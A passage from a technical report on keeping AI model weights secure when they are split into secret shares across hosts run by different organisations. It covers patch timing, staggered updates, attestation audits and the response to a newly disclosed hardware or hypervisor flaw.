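A flaw can also become public before the planned disclosure date. SecurityWeek reports that Asus revealed an earlier AMD microcode flaw by mentioning the fix in the release notes for a test version of its firmware. Other manufacturers' customers could then read about the flaw before they could fix it.

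Changing a setting can sometimes protect hosts sooner than a patch. CVE-2026-99312, a flaw in the hypervisor KVM on AMD servers, lets a virtual machine that runs its own hypervisor reach the server's memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read 127 gigabytes from a server at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, more than twice the size of a 56-gigabyte share. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* notes that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November, but that changing one setting blocked the attack. A host whose virtual machines never run their own hypervisors loses nothing by making that change.

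Operators cannot treat every flaw as an emergency. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, some without a fix. The short deadline should apply to flaws that an attacker can reach and that give access to the share. The inventory should already identify these flaws.

### Updating together or in turn

Updating every host at once fixes a known flaw fastest, but it also spreads a bad update to every host. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for its security software on Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the file had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

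Some of those customers had chosen to run an older version of the program. They still received the file because it came through a separate channel for information about new threats, where that choice did not apply. Delaying updates on a host therefore requires checking every update channel, including those of its security tools.

The CrowdStrike file crashed computers but did not reveal their data. A malicious update sent in the same way could have copied a share from every host. If the hosts update one at a time, staff have time to notice a problem at the first host before the others install the same version.

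Hosts waiting for the update still have the old flaw. The rollout is at a safe point when fewer than *k* hosts run the old version, so that the old flaw alone can't yield enough shares, and fewer than *k* run the new version, in case the update is bad. The threshold *k* determines whether such a point exists.

| Scheme | Update at least this many hosts to stop the old flaw from yielding *k* shares | Update no more than this many until the new version has proved itself |
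|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 |

With 3-of-3 sharing, the owner can update one host immediately and refresh the shares. After that, neither the old flaw nor a fault in the update is enough to expose all three shares, so the owner can wait a few days to update the other hosts. With 2-of-3 sharing, two of the three hosts always run the same version, so a flaw in that version could expose enough shares to recover the secret. The owner has to decide whether the old flaw or a faulty update is the greater danger. If attackers are already using the flaw remotely, two hosts should update the same day. If the flaw is hard to reach and the update is large, waiting is more reasonable.

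Delay also lengthens exposure to unrelated flaws. If hosts A and B normally repair flaws in 15 days, but B always waits two weeks longer than A, the proportion of time when both are vulnerable rises from 0.7% to 1.3%. This increase is tolerable for routine updates if someone actually examines A during those two weeks.

### Auditing what the hosts run

Hosts that start out different tend to become alike as staff replace parts and standardise tools, and some hosts fall behind on updates. Dauterman and colleagues propose an attestation audit that would reveal changes in the software, because each host's enclave reports a hash of the code it runs.

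Each enclave also keeps a log of every version it has run, which does not prevent a bad update but leaves evidence of one. New entries can only go at the end, and each depends on the ones before it, so nobody can remove a version unnoticed. A small fixed program in the enclave receives updates, checks the developer's signature and announces the new digest before running the new code. It runs that code in a sandbox, a restricted environment, so that a malicious update cannot suppress the announcement.

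In the researchers' prototype, these protections increased the time to compute one share of a digital signature from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds, or by 55%. The sandbox caused most of the increase. The test used an ordinary processor, so it is weak evidence of how much the protections would slow a language model on GPUs.

The audit requires the digests to match at every host. That rule conflicts with running library L at A and B and library M at C, and it would raise a false alarm throughout a staggered update. An audit that permits differences needs a list of approved versions, with the hosts that may run each one and the date when approval ends. The owner would then check three things:

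- Each host's digest is on the list for that host and has not expired.
- No version runs at *k* or more hosts, except during an emergency update.
- Each host's log contains no version that the list never included.

This audit takes more work and offers weaker assurance. If libraries L and M each have a monthly release, reviewers must examine 24 releases a year instead of 12. During a staggered update, two releases of each library may be valid at once. When all digests must match, one honest host can expose a different version elsewhere. With several approved versions, a mismatch no longer proves that anything is wrong, so the owner relies on whoever approves the list, and all the hosts share that dependency. Requiring a signature from every host's organisation reduces the risk, and having each organisation build the software separately reduces it further. Attackers can also use a public log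 to see which host runs which version, so an owner may prefer to give the log only to auditors.

Attestation can also enforce repairs. For Fabricked, AMD's bulletin lists the minimum security version that a repaired processor should report. An owner can require hosts to report at least that version before they take part in the next refresh, which leaves an unrepaired host with an old share that can't be combined with the refreshed ones.

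These checks assume that the reports are genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors that extracts the seed used to derive the report-signing key. An attacker with such a seed could sign a report that falsely lists the latest security version. Mior also lets an attacker forge reports. The audit is therefore useful for finding neglected updates and unplanned changes, but it provides only weak evidence that a capable attacker has stayed out.

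### Responding to a newly disclosed flaw

The hosts belong to different organisations, which should agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how to reach one another if their usual systems are unsafe. When a flaw appears in a component the hosts have in common, the first task is to find out how many shares it exposes. Staff at each host should repeat the inventory's checks for the flawed component and work out how long the host has been exposed. Until they report back, the owner should count that host as vulnerable.

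This check can quickly show that a flaw exposes fewer shares than it seems to. In the earlier comparison, the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 exposes B's share at most. A also runs KVM, but the flaw affects only AMD servers and A has an Intel processor, while C uses another hypervisor. With at most one share exposed, B can change the setting and the hosts can refresh without stopping the service for long.

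If the flaw exposes *k* shares, the owner should isolate enough hosts that the attacker can reach fewer than *k*. That means isolating one host under 3-of-3 sharing and two under 2-of-3. The service stops in both cases. The owner should isolate the hosts most likely to be clean, because isolating a host does not help if the attacker already has its share. Staff must also disconnect the management network but leave the power on, because a restart destroys evidence in memory.

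Before repairing anything, each host should save its memory, access records and firmware measurements, and network records from equipment outside the server. A copy of the memory probably contains the host's share. An investigator who collects copies from *k* hosts can rebuild the weights, even after a later refresh, because the copied shares all come from the same period. Each host should therefore encrypt its copy and store it on its own premises. Investigators can compare findings without exchanging the copies.

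Staff should next repair the hosts, beginning with the isolated ones. If an intruder may have had administrator rights on a host, staff should rebuild it from known software, rewrite its firmware and replace every credential it could read, because a patch is not enough. Under 2-of-3 sharing, a rebuilt host can get its share back from the other two through the recovery procedure of Herzberg and colleagues, in which neither reveals its own share. Under 3-of-3 sharing, the other two hosts do not have enough information to restore the share, so the owner has to issue new shares from the offline original.

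The hosts should then replace their communication keys before refreshing the shares. If an intruder is still in one of the hosts during the refresh, the intruder sees the mask, so the hosts will have to refresh the shares again once that host is clean.

Finally, the owner has to judge whether someone already has the weights. Records of past refreshes help with this, because stolen shares can be combined only if they come from the same period or if the attacker has the masks applied between their periods.

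| What the records show | Reasonable assumption |
|---|---|
| The flaw exposed fewer than *k* shares | Not taken through this flaw alone |
| It exposed *k* shares, but never in the same period or in neighbouring ones | Probably not taken, if the hosts erased their old shares and masks |
| It exposed *k* shares in one period, but outside network records rule out a transfer large enough | Probably not taken |
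| It exposed *k* shares in one period, and attackers were using the flaw or the records are missing | Taken |

Old flaws are the hardest to judge because the owner cannot use timing to rule out a theft. The EDK II network flaw, for example, dates from 2008, so it was present in every refresh period of any model now in use. The owner instead has to ask whether an attacker could have reached the flaw, which is unlikely if the server starts from its local disk.

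A limit of 1 megabyte a second on outside traffic allows about 600 gigabytes a week, which is too little to copy an 8-terabyte share but more than enough to copy a 56-gigabyte one. If an attacker controls two hosts, one share could also travel to the other host among the protocol's own messages, so network records should cover traffic between the hosts too.

An owner who concludes that the weights have been stolen should warn anyone whose safety depended on restricted access to the model, and should assume that an unknown party can run it without the owner's safeguards. The owner should find out how the attacker got into the hosts before giving them shares of the next model.
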